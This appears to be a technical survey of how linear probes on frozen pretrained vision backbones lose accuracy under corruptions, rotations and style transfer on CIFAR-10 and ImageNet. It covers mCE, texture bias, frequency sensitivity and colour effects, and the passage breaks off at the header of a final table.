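# Frozen pretrained vision features under style and corruption shifts, and the linear probes that inherit their weakness

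## Frozen features, linear probes and the shifts they are tested on

A pretrained vision network is a neural network that has already learned from a large collection of images and is reused for other tasks. The method of reuse that takes the least computation is to leave the network unchanged, run the new images through it, and train only a small classifier on the numbers it outputs, called features. Researchers call the unchanged network a frozen backbone and the classifier, in its simplest form, a linear probe. This works well while the new images resemble the ones the probe was trained on. Accuracy falls when the test images are rotated, blurred, drained of colour or redrawn as sketches, although a person would still name the same objects. The probe receives only the features, not the image itself, so these changes can affect its predictions only by changing the features.

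### From image to feature vector

A backbone takes an image x, which is a grid of pixel values, and uses many layers of arithmetic to compute a fixed-length list of numbers, the feature vector φ(x). Most backbones in this field are ResNets or vision transformers (ViTs). A ResNet is a convolutional network. Each layer slides small filters over the previous layer's output, and a final step averages each filter's response across all positions in the image. In ResNet-50, which has 50 layers, this average produces 2,048 numbers. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) uses these numbers as features. A ViT cuts the image into square patches and processes them together with one extra slot that belongs to no patch. The values in that slot at the last layer usually serve as φ(x).

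The layers contain millions of weights, which are multipliers that training adjusts. Freezing a backbone means no longer adjusting them, so the same picture always yields the same feature vector, regardless of the new task or any mistakes the classifier on top makes.

### Training the probe

A linear probe computes one score per class from the feature vector:

scores = Wφ(x) + b

Here W is a table of weights with one row per class, and b holds one constant per class. The classifier, traditionally called logistic regression, predicts the class with the highest score. During training, the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The loss is the cross-entropy, which for a single image is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct class. It is large for a confident mistake and almost zero when the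 correct class has a probability near 1. Training changes W and b to lower the average loss. With ResNet-50 features and ten classes, W and b together hold 20,490 numbers, a tiny fraction of the number in the backbone.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the word "probe" for such classifiers and compared them to thermometers. They block the gradient, the signal that corrects weights during training, from passing from the probe into the network, so that the probe measures the network without changing it. They also note that training the probe is a convex problem, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in an inferior local minimum. Bad luck in training is therefore an unlikely reason for a difference in accuracy between probes on two backbones.

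Recipes for training linear probes vary in detail. *Compressive Visual Representations* (2021) gives a common one for ImageNet: 40 passes over the training images by stochastic gradient descent, a search over five learning rates, random crops and flips as the only augmentation, and a central crop at test time. *Does a Shared Temperature Imply a Shared Angular Scale* (2026) uses similar settings, with 100 passes, batches of 256 images and ordinary cross-entropy. Crops and flips never expose the probe to blurred, recoloured or redrawn images. *Simple Disentanglement of Style and Content in Visual Representations* (Ngweta, Maity and colleagues, 2023) tests how a probe handles such unfamiliar images in the simplest setting. It fits logistic regression to the features of clean images, then measures accuracy on a test set in which every image has been altered in the same way. From here on, a probe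 is trained on clean images and tested on altered ones unless stated otherwise.

### Why people use probes

One reason to freeze the backbone is to save compute. If the training images stay fixed, the backbone processes each image only once, and training a probe on the stored vectors takes little further compute. One backbone can also serve many tasks at once, each with its own W and b. Gupta and Passerone (2025), in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, list this use as "embedding extractors" among the main roles of large pretrained vision models.

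The other reason is to measure the quality of the features. Chen and colleagues use the probe's test accuracy as a proxy for it, as does most of the literature on pretraining. The main alternative, fine-tuning, continues to train the whole network on the new task and usually gives higher accuracy. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) concede this in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* but still choose probes. They argue that fine-tuning can hide what pretraining failed to learn, because it adapts the features to each dataset, whereas a linear classifier is too inflexible to hide it. Probes also have few settings to tune, which helped because they had 66 models to compare on 27 datasets, or 1,782 combinations.

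A linear probe's score reflects only the information that a linear classifier can use. Alain and Bengio attached probes to many layers of a ResNet-50 and found that ImageNet error fell from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last. The later layers cannot add information about the image that earlier layers lacked, but they put it into a form that a linear classifier can use. A poor probe score therefore does not prove that the features have lost the object's identity. *Inter-Instance Similarity Modeling for Contrastive Learning* (2023) argues that linear evaluation does not suit representations whose useful structure is non-linear. Similarly, when a probe fails on blurred images, another classifier may still be able to recover the class from φ(x).

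### How the backbones learned their features

Five families of pretraining recur in this subject. In supervised pretraining, the network learns to predict human labels, usually those of ImageNet, and the user then discards its last layer. Contrastive pretraining needs no labels. SimCLR, Chen and colleagues' method, makes two randomly cropped, recoloured and sometimes blurred copies of each image and trains the network to match each copy to the other copy of the same image among all the copies in the batch.

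Masked reconstruction trains a network to fill in hidden parts of an image. The masked autoencoder (MAE) of He, Chen and colleagues, described in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021), receives an image with a high proportion of its patches removed, such as 75%, and learns to predict the missing pixels. Self-distillation uses two copies of one network. In DINO, from *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021), a "student" learns to reproduce the output of a "teacher" on different crops of the same image, while the teacher's weights follow a running average of the student's. DINOv2, as *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026) describes it, adds a masking task in which the student must match the teacher's features, not the pixels, at the hidden patches.

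CLIP, from Radford and colleagues, trains an image network and a text network together on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. The networks learn to match each image in a batch with its caption. CLIP can also classify images without a probe, by comparing an image's features with the text features of the class names. This is called zero-shot classification, and it is used later as a comparison.

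### The test images

Nearly all the clean images come from two datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of low-resolution images, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The usual version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes, with 1.28 million training images and 50,000 held-out images.

Altering images presupposes a view of what may change without changing the label. *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms* (Mitrovic, McWilliams and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a split between content and style. If the task is to tell dogs from giraffes, the parts of the animal are content, and the background, lighting and camera lens are style. But nobody observes content or style directly, and Mitrovic and colleagues admit that whoever picks the alterations has in effect decided what counts as style. Whether rotation counts as style, for example, depends on the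 task, because an upside-down frog is still a frog but an upside-down handwritten 6 is a 9.

The standard set of alterations is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built by running 15 algorithms over the ImageNet validation images:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
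- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruption types comes at five severities, from barely noticeable to ruinous, which makes 75 altered versions of every image. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10. Hendrycks and Dietterich allow training on other distortions but discourage training on these 15, because the benchmark is meant to measure how a model handles corruptions it was not trained on. They supply four extra types for tuning. Ngweta and colleagues test CIFAR-10 probes on rotation, contrast, blur and saturation. This list resembles CIFAR-10-C but only partly overlaps with it, since rotation is not among the 15 types and saturation appears only among the extras.

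Stylized ImageNet changes images more heavily, using style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture in the textures and colours of another. A cat's outline may survive while its fur turns into brushstrokes. *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (Burns and Steinhardt, 2021) reports that a standard ResNet-50, used whole with no separate probe, gets 76.1% of images right on clean ImageNet, 38.1% on ImageNet-C and 7.1% on Stylized ImageNet. Ngweta and colleagues made milder stylized sets, taking the styles from sketches and Picasso-like pictures.

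All of these alter existing images, whereas ImageNet-R collects renditions of ImageNet classes, such as paintings, cartoons and toys, and ImageNet-Sketch collects drawings. Following Taori and others, Radford and colleagues call the first kind of test a synthetic distribution shift and the second a natural one. They distinguish the two partly because techniques that raise accuracy on synthetic shifts often don't consistently raise it on natural ones.

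Frozen features give another reason to separate corruption shifts from style shifts. When x′ is a blurred copy of x, the displacement φ(x′) − φ(x) is well defined and can be attributed to the blur. A drawing of a dog in ImageNet-Sketch has no matching photograph. It shows some other dog, often in a textbook pose on an empty page, and artists leave things out. Content may have changed along with style, so a drop in accuracy there does not isolate the effect of rendering. The advantage of style datasets is realism, since people made the pictures for their own purposes.

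### Four ways to score a model

The simplest measure is shifted accuracy, the share of altered test images that the probe classifies correctly. The drop is clean accuracy minus shifted accuracy, in percentage points. The share kept is shifted accuracy divided by clean accuracy. These measures are not interchangeable, as three invented models show.

| Invented model | Clean accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Drop (points) | Share kept |
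|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 75% | 15 | 83% |
| B | 70% | 62% | 8 | 89% |
| C | 40% | 34% | 6 | 85% |

A has the highest accuracy on shifted images, B keeps the largest share of its clean accuracy, and C has the smallest drop. A is the best choice for labeling altered photographs. The last two columns are more useful for judging how well features withstand the alteration, but they can make weak models look good, since a classifier that guesses at random has no drop and keeps 100% of its accuracy under any shift. A drop should therefore be reported with the clean accuracy. The ranking of real models also depends on the measure. On blurred CIFAR-10 images, Ngweta and colleagues' supervised features score 81.7% and their SimCLR features 80.8%, but the supervised features have fallen by 5.6 points and the SimCLR features by 2.0.

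ImageNet-C has a measure of its own, the mean corruption error, or mCE, for which lower is better. It rests on a baseline, AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. Write E(c, s) for a model's error rate on corruption c at severity s, and A(c, s) for AlexNet's. The corruption error for c is

CE(c) = (E(c,1) + … + E(c,5)) / (A(c,1) + … + A(c,5))

and the mCE is the average of CE(c) over the 15 corruptions, usually written as a percentage, so that AlexNet scores 100 by construction. The division is there because some corruptions are harder than others. Fog, for example, tends to hide an object more than a change of brightness does.

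mCE also weights the corruptions unequally. Suppose there were only two, and AlexNet erred on 90% of noisy images and 50% of brightened ones. A model with errors of 60% and 40% would have an mCE of 73, while one with errors of 70% and 30% would have an mCE of 69. Both models average 50% error, but each point of error raises mCE more on the corruption where AlexNet erred less.

The mCE measures total error on corrupted images, so a model can improve it just by getting better on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also define a relative mCE, which subtracts each model's clean error before the division and so compares how much their error rises under corruption. ResNet-50 has a lower mCE than AlexNet (76.7 against 100) but a slightly higher relative mCE (105.0 against 100). Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that most of the apparent gain in robustness between the two came from better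 overall accuracy.

Comparing mCE values across papers takes care because researchers have prepared the ImageNet-C images in slightly different ways. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) mentions this problem, gives the source of the AlexNet error rates it divides by, and reports the plain average error alongside the mCE.

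## How much accuracy probes lose on altered CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images

Ngweta and colleagues tested each probe on clean pictures and on altered versions of the same pictures, keeping the labels, backbone and probe fixed. The difference in accuracy therefore cannot come from a harder set of pictures or a badly trained probe. They used these results as baselines for PISCO, a repair method covered in a later section. All the results below come from features without the repair.

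The measurements cover two backbones for each dataset. Both CIFAR-10 backbones are ResNet-18s. One is PyTorch's pretrained model, which was trained on labeled ImageNet photographs, and the other was trained with SimCLR on the CIFAR-10 images themselves. The ImageNet backbones are a supervised ResNet-50 and a ViT-Base with 86 million weights that was first trained as a masked autoencoder. All four are small and old by current standards, so the sizes of the drops may not carry over to today's large models.

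### How strong the alterations were

For CIFAR-10, Ngweta and colleagues used a 15° rotation, a contrast factor of 0.3, a saturation factor of 5 and a blur with a sigma of 0.3. They chose strengths that changed the images but left them recognisable. The four settings have no common scale and differ considerably in severity.

The contrast change is strong but destroys little. In the usual definition it pulls every pixel value v toward the average grey level m of the image:

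v′ = m + 0.3(v − m)

The picture keeps only 30% of its range between dark and light, so it looks washed out, but its outlines stay in place. Saturation works the same way on colour, moving each pixel five times further from its own shade of grey. Muted colours turn garish, and vivid ones reach the limit of what a pixel can store.

Rotating a square image by 15° leaves about a tenth of the frame empty at the corners. Software usually fills these corners with black, so some of the accuracy lost on rotated images may come from the black triangles rather than the rotation itself.

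The blur is very light, at least in theory. A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, where a neighbour at distance d gets a weight proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²). If σ is 0.3 pixels, an adjacent pixel gets about 0.4% of the central pixel's weight, and the central pixel supplies roughly 98% of the result. Some software spreads the blur a little wider than this formula implies, but the image is still much less smeared than the word "blur" suggests.

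For ImageNet, they used style transfer to repaint the whole test set four times, each time in the style of a different picture. They generated two of the pictures with the image generator DALL·E 2: a hand-drawn sketch of a dog's face and a portrait of a dog in the style of Picasso's 1907 self-portrait. The other two, a sketch of a woman and a Picasso self-portrait, came from an existing style-transfer project. They set the style strength to 0.3, on a scale where 0 aims to reproduce the photograph and 1 applies the style in full. This shift is mild compared with Stylized ImageNet, on which Burns and Steinhardt's ResNet-50 got only 7.1% right, while the probes here stay above 44%.

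### The measurements

The table gives the accuracy of each probe on clean and altered images. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as right if the correct class is among the five highest scores. It is useful for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, but not for CIFAR-10, which has ten.

| Dataset and backbone | Test images | Accuracy | Drop (points) | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, supervised ResNet-18 | clean | 87.3% | | |
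| | blur | 81.7% | 5.6 | |
| | saturation | 69.9% | 17.4 | |
| | rotation | 67.8% | 19.5 | |
| | contrast | 62.5% | 24.8 | |
| CIFAR-10, SimCLR ResNet-18 | clean | 82.8% | | |
| | contrast | 81.6% | 1.2 | |
| | saturation | 81.0% | 1.8 | |
| | blur | 80.8% | 2.0 | |
| | rotation | 62.0% | 20.8 | |
| ImageNet, supervised ResNet-50 | clean | 75.7% | | 92.7% |
| | dog sketch | 51.6% | 24.1 | 75.2% |
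| | woman sketch | 47.8% | 27.9 | 71.2% |
| | Picasso self-portrait | 47.4% | 28.3 | 70.6% |
| | Picasso dog | 44.5% | 31.2 | 68.6% |
| ImageNet, MAE ViT-Base | clean | 81.1% | | 95.2% |
| | dog sketch | 53.0% | 28.1 | 74.9% |
| | Picasso self-portrait | 51.2% | 29.9 | 72.7% |
| | woman sketch | 50.4% | 30.7 | 71.9% |
| | Picasso dog | 47.2% | 33.9 | 68.6% |

Very little of the accuracy loss is due to chance. An accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about 0.4 points with 10,000 test images, and about 0.2 points with ImageNet's 50,000. The order of SimCLR's three small drops is therefore uncertain, but the large drops are many times the standard error. The study's appendix repeats the ResNet-50 baselines in several tables, and the repeats differ by at most 0.2 points.

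On clean images, the ResNet-50 probe also comes within half a point of the original classifier in both top-1 (ordinary) and top-5 accuracy. PyTorch's pretrained ResNet-50 with its own last layer scores 76.1% top-1 and 92.8% top-5, according to the comments in *feature extractor*, a public script that saves the network's features. The probe's losses on restyled images are therefore unlikely to come from poor training.

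### The costliest alteration depends on the features

Low contrast harms the supervised CIFAR-10 features most, raising the probe's error rate from 12.7% to 37.5% even though the images keep all their outlines. The SimCLR probe loses 1.2 points of accuracy on the same images. Saturation changes lower accuracy by 17.4 points for the supervised probe and 1.8 points for the SimCLR probe.

Rotation is an exception to this pattern, lowering both probes' accuracy by about 20 points. It is the only one of the four alterations that causes a large loss for SimCLR, probably because SimCLR's pretraining recolours and blurs images but does not rotate them (see the section on pretraining).

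How hard an alteration is therefore depends on the features. Even for a single backbone, the ranking of alterations by accuracy lost depends on the strength chosen for each. The supervised probe loses more accuracy when contrast is reduced to a factor of 0.3 than when images are rotated by 15°, but a 40° rotation or a milder contrast change might reverse that order. Comparing two backbones on the same alteration is safer because both receive identical images, so the gap between drops of 24.8 and 1.2 points on low-contrast images reflects a difference between the two sets of features.

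The small losses on blurred images call for the most caution. Ngweta and colleagues describe both sets of features as fairly invariant to blur. The accuracies support that description, but the blur they tested hardly changes the image. If their software used the formula above, a loss of 5.6 points is rather large for the supervised features. They tested only one blur strength, whereas ImageNet-C has five, so we can't tell how quickly the loss would grow with stronger blur.

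A second experiment in the study supports the result for rotation. The researchers also altered some of the training images, in a way that made the alteration a misleading clue to the label. They altered images from half of the classes with probability α and images from the other half with probability 1 − α, then swapped the two probabilities in the test set. The alteration carries no information about the class at α = 0.5, but at α = 1 it separates the two halves perfectly in training and indicates the wrong half for every test image. Rotation again greatly reduced accuracy for both backbones, while the SimCLR probe was less sensitive to contrast and saturation. This evidence is only partly independent because both experiments used the same backbones and alterations, but it shows that the weakness to rotation is not limited to probes trained on clean images.

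### Clean accuracy is a poor guide to the drop

On clean CIFAR-10 images, the supervised backbone's probe is 4.5 points more accurate than the SimCLR backbone's, so someone choosing by clean accuracy would pick the supervised backbone. Its probe also leads by 5.8 points on rotated images, but trails by 19.1 points on low-contrast images and 11.1 points on saturated ones. Averaged over the four alterations, the supervised probe is 70.5% accurate and the SimCLR probe 76.4%. This average weights each alteration equally, though a real application might have many rotated images and few low-contrast ones.

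The two ResNet-18s differ in their pretraining images as well as their use of labels, so these results don't show that pretraining without labels is what makes features robust to recolouring. The supervised network learned from ImageNet photographs, so even unaltered CIFAR-10 images, with their low resolution, were unfamiliar to it, while the SimCLR network learned from CIFAR-10 itself. A fair test would pretrain both networks on the same images, preferably with the same augmentation, because the supervised network might also resist contrast changes if its training had included many of them.

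On clean ImageNet images, the ViT-Base probe is 5.4 points more accurate than the ResNet-50 probe, but it loses more points under all four styles. Its lead shrinks to between 1.4 and 3.8 points, so it is still the better choice for labelling restyled pictures. In top-5 accuracy, the lead disappears on two of the four styles. The probes tie at 68.6% on the Picasso dog set, and ResNet-50 is 0.3 points ahead on the dog sketch set.

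### Restyling costs more than most simple alterations

All eight accuracy drops on restyled ImageNet images are between 24.1 and 33.9 points. Of the eight drops on CIFAR-10, only the supervised probe's drop on low-contrast images is that large. The comparison is loose because the datasets, backbones and alteration strengths all differ. ImageNet also has many similar classes, such as dog breeds, so a small change in the features could be enough to make a probe predict the wrong breed.

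Many of the ResNet-50 probe's errors on restyled images seem to be more than mix-ups between closely related classes, even at a style strength of 0.3. Such mix-ups should usually leave the correct class among the five highest scores, so top-5 accuracy gives a rough check, and it also falls by 17.5 to 24.1 points. On the Picasso dog set, the correct class is outside the top five for nearly a third of all images, compared with about 7% of clean images. Among the probe's mistakes, the share with the correct class in second to fifth place falls from 70% on clean images to 43% on the Picasso dog set.

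The styles rank in a similar order of difficulty for the two ImageNet backbones. With both, probes lose the least accuracy on the dog sketch and the most on the Picasso dog, while the two styles in between swap places. The rankings differ much more on CIFAR-10, where the same contrast change was the worst alteration for one backbone and the mildest for the other.

Four style pictures are too few to show why some styles reduce accuracy more than others. For ResNet-50, accuracy fell by an average of 26.0 points on the two sketch styles and 29.8 points on the two Picasso styles. The two sketches also differ from each other by 3.8 points, so the choice of picture could matter as much as whether it is a painting or a drawing.

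Style transfer rebuilds the whole photograph from a network's features, which can lose fine detail even when the style strength is 0. Some of the 24 to 34 points of lost accuracy may come from this loss of detail and not from the sketch or Picasso style. A test set rebuilt at strength 0 would separate the two effects, but the published results do not include one.

### The MAE backbone had probably seen labels

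The ViT-Base probe's clean accuracy of 81.1% is too high for purely self-supervised MAE features. The published linear-probe result for an MAE ViT-Base is 68.0%, and even ViT-Huge, with about seven times as many weights, reaches 76.6%. A better probe is unlikely to account for the 13 extra points, because Ngweta and colleagues trained theirs for 50 passes over the data, while the published probe had 90 passes and an extra step that normalised the features.

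Fine-tuning the backbone on ImageNet labels would explain the probe's 81.1% accuracy. An MAE ViT-Base reaches 83.6% after full fine-tuning, and a new probe on its features could plausibly score 81.1%. Even fine-tuning only the last of the 24 blocks in the larger ViT-Large raises accuracy from 73.5% to 81.0%. Ngweta and colleagues call their backbone MAE-ViT-Base but do not say which trained weights they used, so that it was fine-tuned is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

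If that is right, both ImageNet backbones learned from ImageNet labels, and the ViT-Base rows provide no evidence about features learned through masked reconstruction alone. The rows may still be informative about restyling, because the standard fine-tuning recipe for MAE applies strong random augmentation, including rotations and changes of colour and contrast. A network trained that way would have been trained on many altered photographs, yet a probe on its features still lost 28 to 34 points of accuracy under a mild change of style.

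## Texture, fine detail and colour as the cues the features depend on

A photograph usually gives several clues to an object's class, including its outline, surface texture, fine detail and colours. Style transfer replaces the texture, blur and noise damage the fine detail, and changes in saturation and contrast rescale differences in colour and brightness.

### Texture against shape

In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the outline and the fur both indicate the same class, so a correct answer does not show which of them the network used. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018) put the two cues in conflict by using style transfer to repaint photographs of objects with textures from other classes, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. For objects without a typical surface, such as bottles, the texture came from a picture of many bottles side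 by side. The test set had 1,280 images from 16 everyday classes. All four networks in the study had classified every source picture correctly, so an unexpected answer on a repainted image could not come from a failure to recognise the original object or texture.

The score, called shape bias, is the share of answers that name the shape's class among those that name either the shape's class or the texture's. People scored 95.9%. Among networks trained on ImageNet, AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. People told to name the texture still often named the shape.

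The exact percentages depend on how the hybrids are made. Many of the hybrids were hard for both people and networks to recognise, and the score excludes answers that match neither class. When Geirhos and colleagues filled plain silhouettes with texture instead of using style transfer, the networks' texture bias was weaker.

Texture alone is enough to classify many ImageNet photographs. BagNet-9, a modified ResNet-50, uses only patches of 9 × 9 pixels, which are too small to show the outline of most objects. It places the correct class among its top five for 70.0% of ImageNet images, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

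Stylized ImageNet removes this shortcut by replacing each picture's texture with one that doesn't indicate the class. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture once, at full strength, in the style of a painting drawn at random from a collection of 79,434. They used AdaIN, which adjusts a network's internal features for the picture so that their means and standard deviations match the painting's, then turns the result back into an image. Even after training on these images, BagNet-9 reaches only 10.0% top-5 accuracy on them, while a ResNet-50 reaches 79.0%. A ResNet-50 trained only on photographs reaches 16.4% on the same stylized images.

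### Shape is in the features, but probes make little use of it

Shape bias describes a network's answers, but its features can contain information that does not affect those answers. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) tested this in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They froze ImageNet-trained networks and trained separate logistic regression classifiers to predict shape and texture from the networks' features of the hybrids. From the last convolutional output of ResNet-50, the classifiers got 66.2% of shapes and 80.9% of textures right, compared with 6.25% for guessing. From AlexNet's convolutional layers, accuracy was higher for shape (77.9%) than for texture (65.6%).

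However, that ResNet-50 output comes just before the averaging step that produces φ(x), and Hermann and colleagues found that shape was harder to decode after that step. A likely reason is that averaging keeps how strongly a filter responded but discards where. A texture looks much the same everywhere, so it loses less from averaging than an outline does.

A classifier trained on ordinary photographs uses even less of the shape information. Hermann and colleagues also trained new classifiers on frozen features of normal ImageNet images, then tested them on the hybrids. Shape bias was 21.9% with supervised ResNet-50 features and 37.0% with SimCLR features, mostly because the SimCLR classifier predicted the texture's class less often (29.4% of hybrids, compared with 48.2% for the supervised classifier). The SimCLR classifier predicted the shape's class for only 17.3% of hybrids, compared with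 13.5%, and predicted neither class for more than half.

In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) estimated how much of the feature vector encodes each cue. They repainted photographs in five textures and formed two kinds of pairs: one photograph in two textures, which shares shape, and two different photographs in one texture. A dimension that encodes shape should have correlated values across the pairs that share shape. If its values follow a bell curve, a correlation of ρ implies at least −½ log(1 − ρ²) of shared information. They added up these scores over all dimensions for each cue and used the totals to divide ResNet-50's 2,048 dimensions among shape, texture and a remainder.

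Training on ImageNet gave an estimated 349 dimensions of the feature vector to shape and 692 to texture, while training on Stylized ImageNet gave 536 to shape and 477 to texture. The shape estimates probably include a good deal of local structure, since BagNet-9 has 276 shape dimensions even though it cannot relate parts of an object that are more than a few pixels apart.

*Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision* (2023) applied the same measure to many models. The shape share ranged from about 18% to 27% and the texture share from 21% to 32%. The correlation between them was −0.91, partly because the shares must add up to 100%. Models that classified objects more accurately tended to have smaller texture shares.

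Islam and colleagues also tested whether frozen features encode which pixels belong to an object. They trained a small convolutional network on the features and scored it by dividing the overlap between the predicted and true regions by the total area the two cover. On ordinary photographs, the ImageNet features scored 79.8% for separating objects from background and 61.6% for labelling each region with its class. On stylised photographs, labelling fell much further, to 8.5%, but separation was also poor at 45.7%, below the 58.0% that features from an untrained network scored on ordinary photographs.

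Most of these measurements come from ResNets and other convolutional networks, and all of them predate 2025. Convolution itself may not cause texture bias. Hermann and colleagues found a shape bias of 23.2% in a ResNet-50 and 20.2% in a version that used local attention instead of convolution. But that version was not a ViT, and both networks were small and trained only on ImageNet. The percentages should not be applied to today's large backbones.

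### Fine detail, blur and noise

Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, each a regular alternation of light and dark. Spatial frequency is the number of times a wave repeats across a given distance. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and shade, and high frequencies carry fur, fine print and the sharpness of edges.

Blur removes high frequencies. A Gaussian blur of width σ multiplies the strength of a wave that repeats every p pixels by

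exp(−2π²σ²/p²)

Under Gaussian blur with σ = 2 pixels, a wave repeating every 40 pixels keeps 95% of its strength, one repeating every 10 pixels keeps 45%, and one repeating every 4 pixels keeps less than 1%. Noise that varies independently from pixel to pixel adds equally to all frequencies. Natural images have little strength at high frequencies, so this noise hides fine detail first.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, showed that both low and high frequencies contain class information. Networks trained and tested on ImageNet pictures filtered down to blobs of colour exceeded 30% accuracy. Accuracy exceeded 50% when the pictures contained only high frequencies, even though they looked almost blank to a person.

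They then added waves of the same overall size to test images, one at a time, and recorded the error rate. Ordinary networks were highly sensitive to every frequency except the lowest. Networks trained on noisy images coped much better with high-frequency waves but worse with the lowest, as did networks trained adversarially, on images with small pixel changes chosen to cause errors. When the added noise contained only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network made less than half as many errors as either of the others.

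The same trade-off appears on CIFAR-10-C. Training on noise or adversarial changes improves accuracy under noise and many kinds of blur, but lowers it under fog and contrast changes, which mostly affect low frequencies. Adversarial training reduced accuracy under the most severe contrast change from 85.7% to 55.3%. Yin and colleagues got a similar result by placing a low-pass filter in front of the network. This supports their explanation that a network that relies less on fine detail relies more on broad patterns, and so loses more accuracy when those patterns change.

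Frequency alone does not explain robustness to corruption. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. They expected this to help with fog, but accuracy under the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. Two alterations can have equal strength at every frequency and still look very different, because their component waves line up differently.

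*Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels* (Petrov and Kwiatkowska, 2022) compares the accuracy of linear probes on ordinary ImageNet images and on images without high frequencies. Probes on the seven standard backbones kept most of their accuracy without the finest detail. The supervised ResNet-50 probe fell from 74% to 68%, the SimCLR probe from 67% to 60%, and the probe on MoCo v2, another contrastive method, from 67% to 62%. Adversarial fine-tuning of MoCo v2 reduced the drop to about 2 points, but the resulting probes scored only 55% to 59% on the filtered images, below the ordinary MoCo v2 probe's 62%.

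Sensitivity to frequency also differs between backbones. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) measures it from the gradient, which gives the effect of a tiny change in each pixel on a model's output. The frequencies that affected the output most depended on the dataset, training method and architecture.

Mild blur did little harm to newer models in a small test. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, blurred 100 images (σ = 2) on which two vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and SmolVLM2-500M, had both answered correctly. Each model's accuracy fell by 3 points. This is weak evidence about the vision features themselves, because the test used so few images and a language model can sometimes guess the answer.

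### Colour and contrast

The first layer of a convolutional network contains filters that respond to simple patterns such as edges and patches of colour. Each computes a weighted sum of nearby pixel values, so the effect of a contrast change follows from arithmetic. The CIFAR-10 contrast change was v′ = m + 0.3(v − m), with m the average grey level. If r is a filter's response to the original image and S is the sum of its weights, the new response is

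r′ = 0.3r + 0.7mS

An edge filter subtracts one side of an edge from the other, so its weights sum to roughly zero and its response shrinks to 30% of its original value. When a filter's weights have a large sum, its response moves towards its response to plain grey.

A uniform shrinkage of the responses can do harm because later layers add fixed constants to them, and those constants do not shrink. If the shrinkage passed through the network unchanged, every feature would only become weaker, which would do little harm. The section on normalisation statistics discusses the problem these constants cause.

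The same arithmetic explains why Yin and colleagues found contrast changes concentrated at low frequencies. The low-contrast image differs from the original by −0.7(v − m) at each pixel. That difference is a faint negative of the picture, so it is also strongest at low frequencies.

Changing saturation scales the differences between colour channels. With a factor of 5, a dull pink pixel with red, green and blue values of 150, 120 and 120 becomes about 234, 84 and 84. Its brightness stays the same, so a filter that measures brightness gives the same response. The gap between red and green grows from 30 to 150, so a filter that subtracts green from red responds five times as strongly. Where vivid pixels reach the limits of the value range, brightness also changes and some detail is lost.

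Removing all colour can do little harm to recognition. When Geirhos and colleagues converted their 160 object photographs to greyscale, the four networks recognised them about as well as the colour versions. The test was easy, with 16 broad classes and only photographs that every network had already classified correctly. Still, it suggests that the supervised CIFAR-10 probe did not lose 17.4 points under high saturation simply because colour information was missing. A likelier cause is that colour filters responded much more strongly than they usually do to natural photographs.

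### Training on stylised images and paintings

If reliance on texture makes features fragile, training on images with misleading textures should make them more robust. Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on Stylized ImageNet, which raised its shape bias from 22% to 81%. The table shows their ImageNet-C errors relative to AlexNet, averaged within each corruption family.

| Training images | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | mCE |
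|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 81.3 | 80.3 | 68.8 | 77.5 | 76.7 |
| Stylised images | 72.2 | 86.1 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 77.3 |
| Both | 67.0 | 75.4 | 65.3 | 69.1 | 69.3 |

A strong shape bias alone did not lower the overall error. Training only on stylised images improved results on noise but worsened them on blur, perhaps because paintings contain many sharp edges and the network came to depend on them. It also cut accuracy on clean photographs from 76.1% to 60.2%, which raises the error under every corruption. Training on both kinds of image improved results on 13 of the 15 corruptions but lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points. Further training on photographs alone restored the clean accuracy, but the mCE rose again to 73.8. Islam and colleagues found only 376 shape dimensions in that final network, close to the original 349.

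Lin, van Zuijlen and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Style Transfer and Paintings Do For Model Robustness?*, asked which property of stylised images improves robustness. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18, so the features they tested were not frozen. With enough data, styles taken from other photographs worked about as well as styles taken from paintings. For most style-transfer methods, the benefit shrank when the style came from a photograph of the same class, so variety seems to matter more than artistic style.

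They also compared real paintings with photographs restyled by SACL, a method that learns each artist's style separately. The next table gives accuracy at naming materials such as wood and glass. For the filtered rows, they removed high frequencies from the added images, a barely visible change. The last column gives accuracy on photographs from a different collection.

| Training images | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | New photographs |
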